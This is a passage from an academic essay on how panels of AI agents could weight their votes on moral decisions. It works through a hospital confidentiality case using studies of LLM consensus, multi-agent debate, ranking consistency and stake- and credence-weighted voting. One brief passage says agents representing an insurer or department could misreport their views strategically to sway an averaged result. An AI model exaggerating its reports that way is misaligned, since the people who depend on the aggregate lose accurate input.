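The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how much the odds that an act is acceptable rise when a model gives it the model's average score for acceptable acts. Llama-2-13B's scores barely change the odds because they hardly differ between acceptable and unacceptable acts. The researchers expected a well-calibrated model to average near 1 for acceptable acts and near 0 for unacceptable ones, but no model came close.

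They also used the F1 score to measure how well each model's verdicts matched the group's. The score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model accepts acts that the group rejects, or vice versa.

| Model | Justice | Virtue | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.73 | 83.01 | 78.57 | 78.02 | 81.81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.78 | 67.56 | 74.52 | 78.20 | 60.40 |
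| GPT-3.5 | 74.05 | 77.13 | 56.49 | 65.86 | 68.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.25 | 63.37 | 37.68 | 41.55 | 45.06 |

GPT-4o-mini matched the group best on four of the five theories. It had also written the summaries that all the models read, which may have helped it. Llama-2-13B matched worst on every theory except justice, and adding a fifth model, Moonshot-v1-8k, did not change this.

### What "reliable" means here

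A model that does well by this method is close to the consensus, which is calculated only from the models' own scores. Yuan and colleagues write that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and that their framework "emphasizes coherence over correctness". They want a reference point that balances several perspectives.

That is a reasonable aim, but it changes what the weights can justify. If four agents share a prejudice and a fifth does not, the fifth will look unreliable. The hospital could use such weights to identify which agents are typical of the group, but not to tell a patient that the agents with the most weight had proved better at ethics.

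The researchers also retrained Llama-2-13B, the model that disagreed most with the group. They adjusted only a small added output layer and the model's representations of the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism". Its agreement with the group rose from 37.68 to 58.96 on deontology and from 41.55 to 49.76 on utilitarianism. In their view, a successful correction suggests that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. It does suggest that the consensus has a pattern a model can learn, but so does a consistent prejudice. Retraining dissenters also reduces the independence of the agents' errors, which the log-odds rule requires.

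Another test added a fake voter that scored every dilemma 0 or 1 at random. With plain averaging, the fake voter matched the group's verdicts better than any real model did, with agreement of 72.00 to 81.47 depending on the theory. This happened because the real models mostly gave scores near the middle, so an extreme score could push the average past 0.5 in either direction. If the four real models average between 0.375 and 0.625, the fake voter alone decides the verdict.

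The weighted method handled the random voter well. That voter's agreement with the group was only 41.77 to 55.64, and no real model's agreement changed by more than 0.07 points. This is a good reason to prefer the weighted method to a plain average when voters differ in how boldly they score. But a random voter is easier to discount than a shared prejudice, because its scores are unrelated to anyone else's.

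The method did worse with four Llama models of different sizes. Their agreement with their own consensus ranged from 39.82 to 69.24 on deontology and from 43.08 to 78.87 on utilitarianism. Retraining the weakest, Llama-2-7B, lowered its agreement to 37.89 on deontology and 39.05 on utilitarianism. The researchers take this as a sign of honesty, since the method "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists". Yet the program produced a verdict for every dilemma. A hospital that looked only at the verdicts would miss the weak consensus, which showed in the agreement scores and the failed retraining.

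The researchers compared the models' consensus with crowdworkers' ratings of 400 dilemmas on a scale from 1 (totally immoral) to 6 (totally moral). The consensus matched the crowdworkers on 56.25% of dilemmas under deontology and 60.75% under utilitarianism, whereas a coin toss would match 50%. Those figures rose to 67.53% and 77.92% on dilemmas that the crowdworkers found totally moral or totally immoral, but these are the questions where the hospital least needs help.

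It is hard to say who was right when they differed, because the crowdworkers were not experts in ethics and people disagreed among themselves. In a separate set of ten example dilemmas, an Asian and a European group of annotators reached different verdicts on three. One concerned a man who didn't want to keep his former fiancée's cat while she worked abroad. The European group found his behaviour acceptable under both theories, while the Asian group and the models found it immoral.

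### Talking before the vote

Agents that discuss a case before they vote may lose the differences the weights were meant to use. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models from different developers 1,000 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one group or another. The models first voted privately. If they disagreed, they saw one another's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds. They ended up unanimous on 947 of the dilemmas.

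The researchers measured how much each feature of a dilemma, such as the number of lives at stake, changed the models' choices, and compared this with its effect on the millions of people who had answered the original survey. Across nine features, the average gap between models and people was 0.209 for the private votes and 0.315 after discussion, where 0 would be a perfect match. Discussion made moderate preferences nearly absolute. For example, people usually spare humans over animals, but after discussion the models did so almost without exception, and the gap on this feature grew from 0.030 to 0.368. However, discussion brought the models closer to people on age and gender.

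Much of the change came from agents in the minority giving in. An agent that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote as one that started in the majority, after adjusting for other factors. Qwen was closest to human preferences before discussion, with a gap of 0.111, but it changed its vote more often than any other model and its gap rose to 0.320. After discussion, all five models had gaps between 0.305 and 0.320, so reweighting their final votes would have made almost no difference. A hospital that uses weights should therefore record the agents' private votes before any debate.

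Todorov and colleagues decline to call the decisions after discussion morally worse, because they have no ground truth. Also, their human benchmark comes from people who answered alone, and people might shift in a debate too. The experiment shows that a panel's moral views can differ a lot from those of its members, so testing the agents one at a time is not enough.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* provides further evidence of this. It reports that models in groups became more willing to harm one person directly for the benefit of others. Their willingness did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch. Each group consisted of copies of a single model, which talked for six rounds. The copies had the same training and read the same dilemma, so no agent could have corrected the others with facts that only it knew.

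Human groups show a similar shift, which researchers attribute to greater attention to consequences. The cause of the shift seemed to vary between models. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a moral rule when the benefit was large. Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall outcomes, which the greater good cannot justify. Keshmirian and colleagues warn that clinical agents with such a tendency could conflict with a physician's duty to do no harm.

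### Rankings that averaging creates

Weighting votes also presupposes that an agent's moral views are stable enough to score. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by checking for transitivity. If an agent judges A worse than B, and B worse than C, it should judge A worse than C. Otherwise no ranking of the three can explain its choices.

Researchers gave five models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. The stories came in six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which made 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model was more likely than not to follow a single ranking on every pair. Only eight sets met a stricter threshold of 90%. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which story came first changed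 the ranking or the violations of transitivity.

When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. The rankings resembled those of most people in an earlier study. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the model's ranking in any single set.

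Suppose the hospital asks an agent to compare three wrongs: breaching the patient's confidence, lying to the family, and leaving the family unprepared. The hospital asks about each pair in both orders and records the probability that the agent answers yes.

| Question | First order | Reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the breach worse than the lie? | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Is the lie worse than leaving them unprepared? | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
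| Is the breach worse than leaving them unprepared? | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

In the first order, the agent's ranking is circular because it treats the breach as worse than the lie, the lie as worse than leaving the family unprepared, and leaving them unprepared as worse than the breach. In the reversed order, each of these judgments is reversed. The averages, however, rank the breach worst, the lie next, and leaving the family unprepared last. A hospital that looked only at the averages would think the agent had clear priorities, although the agent had none in either order.

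Wasson and colleagues read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word, before the model could reason. Models that reason first might choose more consistently. People also change their moral choices when someone rewords or reorders the question. Still, a hospital should check whether an agent's choices are stable in each case before it averages the agent's answers into a reliability score.

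### What a test could measure

Most research still tests models' moral competence by comparing their verdicts with a reference standard. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 papers they surveyed did this, while only 10 tested whether a verdict fell within an acceptable range. The researchers would rather test whether an agent is reasonable, meaning that it reaches acceptable verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes.

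The hospital could start with the factual parts of a question, such as whether the family already knows, whether the disease is hereditary, and whether the patient will stop coming to appointments if the hospital breaks the confidence. Later events or medical records can settle some of these, so a competence of 0.9 has its ordinary meaning of being right 90% of the time, and log-odds weights make sense. Good moral judgment depends on such facts, but an agent could predict everyone's behaviour perfectly and still give the patient's privacy no importance.

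It also matters whether an agent notices the relevant facts. Nearly every paper in the survey tested the model on a description that already picked out the morally important features. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%. The hospital could instead give its agents a full patient file in which the request for privacy appears once, in a nurse's note, and see which agents find it.

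Consistency is easy to test, even without knowing the right answers. The hospital can swap the order of the options or change the patient's name, and an agent's vote should stay the same. If it changes, the hospital has good reason to distrust the agent. But Wasson and colleagues stress that passing is not enough, since an agent may rank its options consistently for reasons unrelated to morality. A consistently cruel agent would also pass. More complicated tests also require someone to decide which cases are morally alike, which is itself a moral judgment.

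Testing an agent's reasons comes closer to testing what people usually mean by good judgment. According to Hills, someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case. The hospital might ask an agent why it voted for silence, then change the diagnosis to a contagious disease and see whether the agent recognises what has changed. Examiners can assess an argument without agreeing with its conclusion, as Singer notes teachers do when grading essays. But there are often competent arguments for both sides, so high marks for reasoning may not favour either vote. An agent's stated reasons may also have had no influence on its verdict, and none of the 69 papers surveyed checked for this.

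Lastly, the weights could track agreement with the people affected. The hospital could describe past decisions to patients and families, ask which ones they would accept, and score the agents against their answers. Their agreement is more relevant than that of anonymous crowdworkers because patients and families will live with the results. But they may be mistaken, and a patient and a family may want opposite things. An agent that matches their answers may also represent them well without being a good judge of what is right, and giving it more weight for representing them needs a different justification.

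These tests seem better at identifying agents that should have no vote than at grading those that remain. An agent that changes its verdict when the options change places, or that overlooks the patient's request for privacy, should not be on the panel. It is much harder to see how a result on any of these tests could show that one agent's moral judgment deserves 5.4 times the weight of another's. Without such a result, the hospital has no moral track record to justify unequal weights, although it could still weight the agents' answers to factual questions unequally.

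### A doctor's word and a moral expert's

Even if the hospital could identify the best moral judge, many philosophers think that deferring to that judge would be different from following a doctor's advice without understanding it, as patients do all the time. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes John, who regards Stephanie as a moral expert and relies only on her word in concluding that eating meat is permissible. This seems suspicious in a way that relying on an expert for a fact about geography does not.

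In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath presents the contrast as a problem for moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of our opinions. If there are, an expert should be able to report them like any other facts, and it is unclear why John should not simply believe Stephanie. People who want to weight moral votes by reliability face the same problem, because they also treat a moral vote as a report of a fact.

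Hills explains the contrast by John's lack of moral understanding. She calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". It can give John knowledge but not moral understanding, which is a set of abilities he must develop through practice. He can't explain why eating meat is permissible or work out what follows for hunting. If he acts on Stephanie's word, he may do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. A patient who takes a pill without knowing how it works seems to lose nothing comparable.

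Other philosophers think the contrast is smaller than it looks. Karen Jones describes Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it. When women tell him that a man is sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why. Nguyen (2010), in *Autonomy, Understanding, and Moral Disagreement*, argues that moral judgment is as fallible as other kinds of thinking, so other people's views should affect our confidence in our own. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that understanding is better than mere knowledge but denies that this makes it bad to accept reliable testimony. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, disputes the separation between moral understanding and moral knowledge, and treats moral understanding as simply the ability to know right from wrong.

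Hills accepts part of this. She thinks relying on someone else's moral judgment is usually less than ideal, but people with poor judgment may do better to follow advice. That seems right, so the need for deference is not in itself an objection to moral experts. If an agent reliably noticed wrongs that the hospital's staff overlooked, the staff should take its warnings seriously, as Peter should take the women's.

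But the hospital's decision also affects the patient, who has not agreed to defer to anyone. A patient can usually refuse a drug that a doctor recommends, but has no such choice when five agents vote on whether to reveal a diagnosis and the staff defer to the result. The patient could also reasonably ask why the hospital broke a confidence. Citing the higher weighted total would not answer that question, because it is pure moral testimony, a verdict given without the moral reasons for it.

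The majority's reasons may not help justify a decision, because agents can vote the same way for different reasons. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) ran two debates about who should get scarce ventilators, each with six AI personas that held different moral views. Both panels favoured a lottery weighted for clinical need and fairness, but by different arguments. Replacing a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist with a Kantian and a legal adviser also changed the final positions of the four personas that stayed. A hospital relying on such a vote would therefore need a justification it was prepared to defend itself, whatever the agents' reasons.

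Dowding argues that people should accept agencies' advice on moral issues, but not because anyone at those agencies knows better than others what is moral. On that view, even a perfect reliability score would show only whose advice the hospital should hear.

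## Representation: weights that stand for people, stakes or moral theories

An agent that represents others gets its voting weight from whom or what it represents, rather than from its own ability. It may represent a large group, people with a lot to lose, or a moral theory that the hospital finds plausible. If the hospital replaced the agent with another that represented the same patients equally well, the weight should stay the same.

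### Building representatives from survey answers

Suppose one agent speaks for 300 patients and another for 100 nurses. Giving the first agent three times the weight seems natural, because with equal weights each nurse would count as much as three patients. This argument works only if each agent knows what its group wants. Some theorists would instead weight the agents by the square roots of their group sizes, for reasons to do with voting power.

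Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a model of each of 1.3 million people so that a machine could follow the combined opinions of society. Their system has four steps:

1. **Data collection.** Visitors to the Moral Machine website compared pairs of outcomes of self-driving car accidents. In all, 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 each.
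2. **Learning.** A program describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of children who die and whether they were crossing legally. It gives each person a list of 23 feature weights, β. The person's typical score for an outcome *x* is β · *x*, each feature times its weight, added up. The person picks *x* over *z* with probability Φ(β · *x* − β · *z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%. The program chooses the β that makes the person's actual answers most likely.
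3. **Summarisation.** The program averages all the lists into one.
4. **Aggregation.** In an emergency, the car scores each available outcome with the average list and picks the highest.

The averaging takes place in advance because a car has only a split second to decide. After that, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that many common rules would accept the same outcome as a winner when applied to the summary model. These rules include plurality, where the option with the most first places wins, and the Borda count, where each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it.

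To see how much the averaging had lost, the researchers compared the summary model's choices with the Borda winners among a sample of the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. But the individual models may not reflect the voters' preferences accurately. In a simulation with 30 comparisons per voter, 84.3% of the winners picked using the learned models matched those picked using the voters' true preferences, and the real voters had made only half as many comparisons. The researchers also acknowledge that users may have given the dilemmas little thought, and that letting someone's gender or profession decide whether they live is contentious.

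A hospital could predict voters' choices more accurately with fewer people. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a related project on distributing donated food in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy.

The third step is not quite one person, one vote, because someone who answers consistently gets larger feature weights than someone who wavers, and so pulls the average further. Suppose two people favour silence with a score difference of 0.5 each, which means they choose it 69% of the time, and a third favours telling the family with a difference of 2, and chooses that 98% of the time. The average is (0.5 + 0.5 − 2)/3 = −0.33, so the third person wins. Perhaps firm opinions should count for more, but that needs an argument, and here their extra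 influence is a by-product of the arithmetic.

### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies this averaging in a population with two groups. The members of each group share one list of feature weights, which can be drawn as an arrow of length 1. If the options vary at random in every direction, groups with arrows at 90° disagree on half of all pairs of options, and groups with opposite arrows disagree on all of them. The system averages the arrows in proportion to the groups' sizes, and only the direction of the average affects its choices.

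For a minority of 30%, the model gives these results when everyone is honest:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of the disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups move further apart. A group with unusual values therefore has the least influence when it most needs it. But if the two groups voted on each case, the minority would lose every dispute. Averaging is unfair to the minority only by the standard of proportional influence, and majority voting falls much further short of that standard.

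The result is worse if people misreport their views. Suppose the 30% minority exaggerates to pull the average towards its view. The majority can exaggerate by about 25° in the opposite direction, which cancels the minority's effect and brings the average to the majority's true view. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group randomises its reports or can gain by changing them. If the groups are almost opposed, more than about 155° apart in this example, no such outcome exists. They also argue informally that this doesn't require collusion, because individuals who know the group sizes and the current average would exaggerate on their own.

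Visitors to a website had little reason to work out how best to exaggerate, but an agent that represents an insurer or a hospital department might have plenty of reason to, and it could do so in a moment.

Feffer and colleagues consider replacing the average with a separate median for each feature. In their model this removes the incentive to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another method draws one person at random and follows that person's preferences. It gives a 30% minority a 30% chance of getting its way, and nobody gains by lying. But it ignores everyone else, and critics have long thought it leaves too much to chance. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula will be enough, and suggest also giving people ways to discuss their conflicting values.

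### Who counts, and how anyone finds out

Someone has to decide whose views to collect before anyone can average them. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, by Seth Baum (2020; not Slavkovik's co-author), looks more closely at the choices that Baum and Slavkovik say designers still have to make: standing, measurement and aggregation.

Standing is the question of who counts. A self-driving car that learns only from its passengers may drive faster and pollute more, because the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. In the hospital example, the patient and the family are obvious candidates for standing. A daughter who may have inherited the disease also has a claim, and so do future patients, who may hide their symptoms if they hear that the hospital breaks confidences. Future patients can't answer a survey, so somebody must choose a person to speak for them.

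Measurement is the question of how to find out the views of those who count. Seth Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from watching her would speed, while a car that asked her how people should drive would save energy. One could argue that either method finds her real view. Some writers prefer to use the views people would hold after long reflection, but then the designer must decide how they reflect and for how long. Reflection can also lead to conclusions that most people would reject, such as the philosopher David Benatar's view that it is wrong to have children.

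Combining the views, or aggregation, brings back the problems of averaging and adds new ones. Suppose one person thinks a confidence must never be broken and another thinks a family must never be deceived. A program that measured the strength of their views might rate both as infinite. It could then add them up only by treating at least one as weaker than its holder believes it to be.

A designer can't leave these questions to the machine, because any procedure it used to answer them would already count some people and leave out others. Seth Baum compares this to women gaining the vote, which in the United States and elsewhere first happened through the votes of men.

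He also describes a problem peculiar to AI. If an AI system and each of its copies had standing, its owner could outvote humanity by making more copies, but refusing the copies standing might be unjust if they had minds like ours. As long as agents only represent people, though, the hospital should simply attach the weight to the people, so that 300 patients count as 300 whether one agent represents them or a thousand do.

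### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power in any decision "should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a national election. When one person's stake is much larger than everyone else's, equal votes allow people with much less at stake to outvote that person.

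Suppose telling the family would reduce the patient's well-being by 10 units, but increase the husband's by 4 and that of each of two adult children by 2. The family wins 3 to 1 if votes are equal, but the patient wins 10 to 8 if votes are proportional to stakes.

That is also the better outcome by total well-being, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that this is no accident. If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, and each vote weighs as much as that person's gain or loss, then the winning side's gains always exceed the losing side's losses. Their theorem also allows extra concern for the worst off. If *I*(*x*) is a person's level of well-being under option *x*, the weight is

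|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|,

where *f* is a function that rises more slowly at higher levels. If *f* is the square root, a patient who would fall from 16 to 9 has a stake of 4 − 3 = 1. A relative who would rise from 100 to 121 also has a stake of 11 − 10 = 1, although the relative's gain is three times the patient's loss. The weights must be worked out separately for each pair of options, since the patient may care a great deal whether the hospital tells the family and very little whether it asks for permission once or twice.

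A hospital that knew all this might still need a vote, because it may know how much a decision matters to someone without knowing which option they prefer. A husband may have a lot at stake in learning the diagnosis, but only he can say whether he would rather know.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for technical competence, because knowledge gives an expert no right to represent other people's interests. Experts should influence a decision by persuading those who make it. The exception is a group whose members all want the same thing and differ only in what they know, which is the case the log-odds rule was made for. When people can't represent themselves, their share of the vote should go to whoever is most likely to take proper account of their interests. By this reasoning, an agent that spoke for an unconscious patient would have the patient's full weight, even if it was poor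 at diagnosis.

The principle doesn't protect the patient as firmly as a right would. If a third child stood to gain 3 units, the family would win 11 to 10. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think of rights such as freedom of thought as cases in which only one person has a stake, but a family also has a stake in a relative's illness.

### A rival criterion

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) also argues that weights should follow stakes, but for the sake of autonomy, meaning people's control over their own lives. Under its Independent Proportionality Criterion, a person's weight on a decision depends only on how much that decision affects their interests compared with everyone else's, regardless of how much say they have in other decisions.

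Their main example has three people and three proposals. Each person supports the proposal that affects them most and opposes the other two. With equal votes, every proposal fails 2 to 1, so nobody gets what matters most to them. If votes are weighted by stake, and each person has a stake of 6 in their own proposal and 2 in each of the others, every proposal passes 6 to 4.

Goodin and Tanasoca suggest instead that everyone should have the same total amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby reply that this equalises votes for their own sake, without regard to what votes are for. A chronically ill patient who faces ten serious decisions would have less say in each than a patient who faces only one.

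There are two good objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey. First, people don't always vote for what is good for them, so extra votes for the disadvantaged may help pass policies that make their situation worse. Second, somebody has to choose the theory of justice that sets the weights, in particular how much priority the worst off should get. If people disagree about justice, they should make that choice together, but it has to be made before they can hold the weighted vote.

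A third objection is weaker. Angell and Huseby say that, on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's definition, a slightly disadvantaged person whom a decision barely affects would have a bigger stake than a well-off person whose whole future depends on it. This doesn't follow from the theorem, in which a person's stake depends on how much the decision changes their situation. If the well-off person would fall from 100 to 64 and the disadvantaged person from 81 to 80, their stakes under the square-root version would be 2 and 0.06.

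The rich own more things that a decision can affect, so both proposals may favour them. Angell and Huseby admit that some rich people would end up with more influence than some poor ones, but they argue that a large sum of money need not be a large interest. A billionaire's loss on one investment may matter less than a poor community's loss of a place central to its way of life.

### How much stakes can improve a vote

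Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, measure the benefit of weighting votes by stakes. They had in mind a debate over taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Suppose that of every 100 residents, 10 are renters who would each gain 100 units of well-being if the city allowed taller buildings, and 90 are homeowners who would each gain 1 unit if it refused. Allowing the buildings would produce 1,000 units and refusing would produce 90, but if every vote counts equally, the proposal loses by 90 to 10. If votes are weighted by stakes, it wins by 1,000 to 90.

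A voting rule's distortion is the total well-being under the best option divided by the total under the winning option, in the worst case. If voters only rank the options and the rule doesn't involve chance, distortion has no upper limit, because rankings don't show how much each voter has at stake. Weighting votes by stakes reduces distortion to at most *m*, the number of options, if the group uses plurality and measures a stake as the gap between a person's best and worst outcomes. No rule without chance can guarantee less than *m* − 1. This is still a loose guarantee, since with four options the best one could produce up to four times as much well-being as the winner.

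The same weights don't prevent very bad outcomes under most other popular voting rules. Those rules can elect an option that no voter ranks first and that may give everyone zero well-being. This is a worst case, and Flanigan and colleagues say results may be much better in typical elections.

Rough estimates of stakes are often good enough. If the weights overstate some people's stakes by up to a factor of δ, distortion grows by at most the same factor. In the housing example, the renters would still win by 100 to 90 if the city underestimated their stakes tenfold.

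### Who measures the stakes

The hospital could estimate everyone's stakes, but it has interests of its own. It may fear a lawsuit from the patient more than a complaint from the family, or the other way round. If it asks the people involved, they have an incentive to exaggerate. An AI agent could make the estimates, but whoever chose and instructed it would have considerable power over the result.

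Angell and Huseby note that collecting such data may intrude on people's privacy. In a disclosure case, it could also defeat the purpose of the vote, because the hospital can't ask a daughter how much learning about a hereditary disease would matter to her without strongly hinting that there is one.

Flanigan and colleagues suggest letting voters reveal their stakes through their choices. Each voter gets the same budget for several votes, and the squares of their weights may add up to at most 1. Someone with a stake of 4 in one decision and 3 in another does best to use weights of 0.8 and 0.6, which are in the same proportion. Like Goodin and Tanasoca's equal total, this method has the drawback that a person with a lot at stake in every decision gets no larger a budget than anyone else. The organisers would therefore have to choose a set of decisions in which everyone's total stakes are fairly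 similar. The calculation also assumes that voters report their preferences honestly, know nothing about how others will vote, and believe that their influence is proportional to their weight.

A hospital might use this method to set rules on visiting hours and shared rooms. It would be a strange way to decide a question about one patient's privacy, because the patient would have to give up influence over other decisions to protect it. Letting people buy votes with money would be worse. As Flanigan and colleagues point out, poorer people may buy fewer votes because they need the money more, even when they have just as much at stake.

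### Moral theories as voters

An agent can also represent a moral theory, much as Greene and colleagues imagined, and its weight can then be the hospital's credence in that theory. Baum and Slavkovik's credence-weighted sum would combine the agents' evaluations, but only if all the theories use the same scale.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) shows what can go wrong when moral theories are weighted by credence without a common scale for their scores. A runaway trolley will hit five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Under a utilitarian theory, the score depends on how many people are harmed, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing −5. Under a rule-based theory, only harm that one causes counts, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing 0. With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, diverting gets a weighted total of −1 and doing nothing gets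 −2.5, so diverting wins. But diverting could just as well score −10 under the rule-based theory, since nobody knows how that theory's units compare with a count of victims. Its weighted total would then be −5.5, and doing nothing would win.

The philosopher William MacAskill, whose work Ecoffet and Lehman build on, treats the problem as a vote in which the theories are the voters and the credences are their weights. Some theories only rank the options, with no measure of how much better one is than another. For these he proposes the Borda count, which uses only the rankings, so the choice of units can't affect it. It also takes account of second choices, which a rule of following the most credible theory would ignore.

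Suppose the hospital has a credence of 0.40 in a theory that puts privacy first, 0.35 in one where only benefits matter, and 0.25 in one that stresses care for relationships.

| Option | Privacy (0.40) | Benefit (0.35) | Care (0.25) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Ask the patient again | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Tell the family | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The winning option is to ask the patient again, although only the least credible theory ranks it first. No theory ranks it last, which makes it a sensible choice for a hospital that isn't sure which theory is right.

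A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that adding a losing option can change which option wins. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.6 favours silence and one with 0.4 favours telling the family in person. Silence wins, 0.6 to 0.4. Someone then adds the option of telling the family by voicemail, which both theories rank below telling them in person but the second ranks above silence. With two points for first place and one for second, silence scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and telling the family in person scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so the hospital now tells them in person.

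### Votes that an agent can learn

Some moral theories measure how much better one option is than another, but in units that can't be compared across theories. MacAskill proposes variance voting, which rescales each theory's values to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, multiplies them by the credence in that theory, and adds the results. Ecoffet and Lehman adapted this to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards over many steps. A theory's vote for an action is the action's expected future value minus the average over all available actions, divided by how widely the theory's values for actions typically spread in the situations the program meets. A theory therefore has more influence in situations where, by its own standards, more is at stake than usual.

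They compared it with a method they call Nash voting, in which each theory has an agent with a fixed budget. The agent learns to spend votes for or against actions to get what its theory values most. The program multiplies each agent's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total.

A trolley problem with three options shows the difference. The trolley will hit five people unless someone pushes a large man in front of it, which harms only him, or switches it to a track where it harms two people. The last two columns give the votes rescaled as if this were the only decision.

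| Option | Utilitarian value | Rule-based value | Utilitarian vote | Rule-based vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.98 | −1.37 |
| Switch tracks | −2 | −1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −1.37 | 0.98 |

With a credence of 0.5 in each theory, switching gets 0.39 and the other two options get −0.20 each. Switching is not the top option under either theory, but it is close to the best under both, and it wins at any utilitarian credence between 0.25 and 0.75. Under Nash voting, the agent with the higher credence puts its whole voting budget on its preferred option, so the group either pushes the man or does nothing. Compromises began to appear when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the agents without telling them which theory they would face.

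Variance voting is also vulnerable to the voicemail problem. In the simpler trolley case, with five people on one track and one on the other, it diverts the trolley if the credence in the utilitarian theory is above 0.5. Now add a third option that would harm 300 people and has a score of −10 under the rule-based theory. This option is not the best under either theory, but it makes the difference between one victim and five tiny on the utilitarian scale, so the required credence rises to 0.89. Nash voting avoided this problem in the experiments, but it often failed to settle on stable votes. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule without chance or a dictator can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, so designers have to choose which fault to accept.

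Choosing a moral theory at random is a way round Arrow's theorem, but a dangerous one. Feffer and colleagues' random draw could pick a theory instead of a person, with a probability equal to the theory's credence. If the program drew again for each decision, a theory with a credence of only 0.001 would have a 63% chance of being picked at least once in 1,000 decisions. If that theory favoured a catastrophic action, following it once would be enough to cause the catastrophe.

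A series of votes can also produce a result that no theory supports. In another of Ecoffet and Lehman's tests, someone has to lie to a guard before pushing the man. With a standard learning method, the utilitarian agent voted for the lie because it wrongly expected to win the next vote too, so the program often told the lie and then let the trolley hit the people anyway. Training each agent to predict from what the group would actually do next solved this. A hospital could make the same mistake if it asked a relative to come in urgently and only then voted on whether to tell them anything.

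These experiments used small grids and two very simple theories. They show how the voting methods behave, but a program with a realistic version of either theory would be much harder to build.

### Whose credences

Giving some citizens fewer votes may insult them by implying that their judgment is worth less. This objection doesn't apply to moral theories, because a theory can't be insulted and has no interests to harm if the hospital gives it a credence of 0.05. Weighting all theories equally would be unreasonable, since it would give a carefully defended theory no more weight than one somebody just made up. It would also let people double a theory's influence by splitting it into two nearly identical versions. With credences, the two versions would share the original weight.

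But people believe in moral theories, and some build their lives around them. A patient whose religion forbids breaking a confidence might learn that the hospital gives that religion's ethics a credence of 0.02, and could fairly ask whose credence that is. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the credences could come from the system's designer or from a survey of the people concerned. If they come from the designer, one person's moral opinions govern everyone else's treatment, and stating them as decimals only makes them look scientific. If they come from a survey, the weights reflect how many people hold each theory, and Seth Baum's questions about who counts apply again.

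The best answer to the objection seems to be that, for a decision about a single patient, the hospital could use that patient's own credences. This would help mainly with patients who can't speak for themselves but whose values are known, since a patient who is awake can say what they want. It doesn't help when two patients with different values need the same bed, because at least one of them may reject whichever credences the hospital uses.

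## Influence: what unequal weights do under social choice theory

An agent influences a decision only when changing its vote would change the result. Voting power measures how often that happens, and it depends on everyone's weights and on the quota. An agent's weight therefore does not show how much influence it has, whether the weight comes from test scores, trust or the people the agent represents.

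### Weight and voting power

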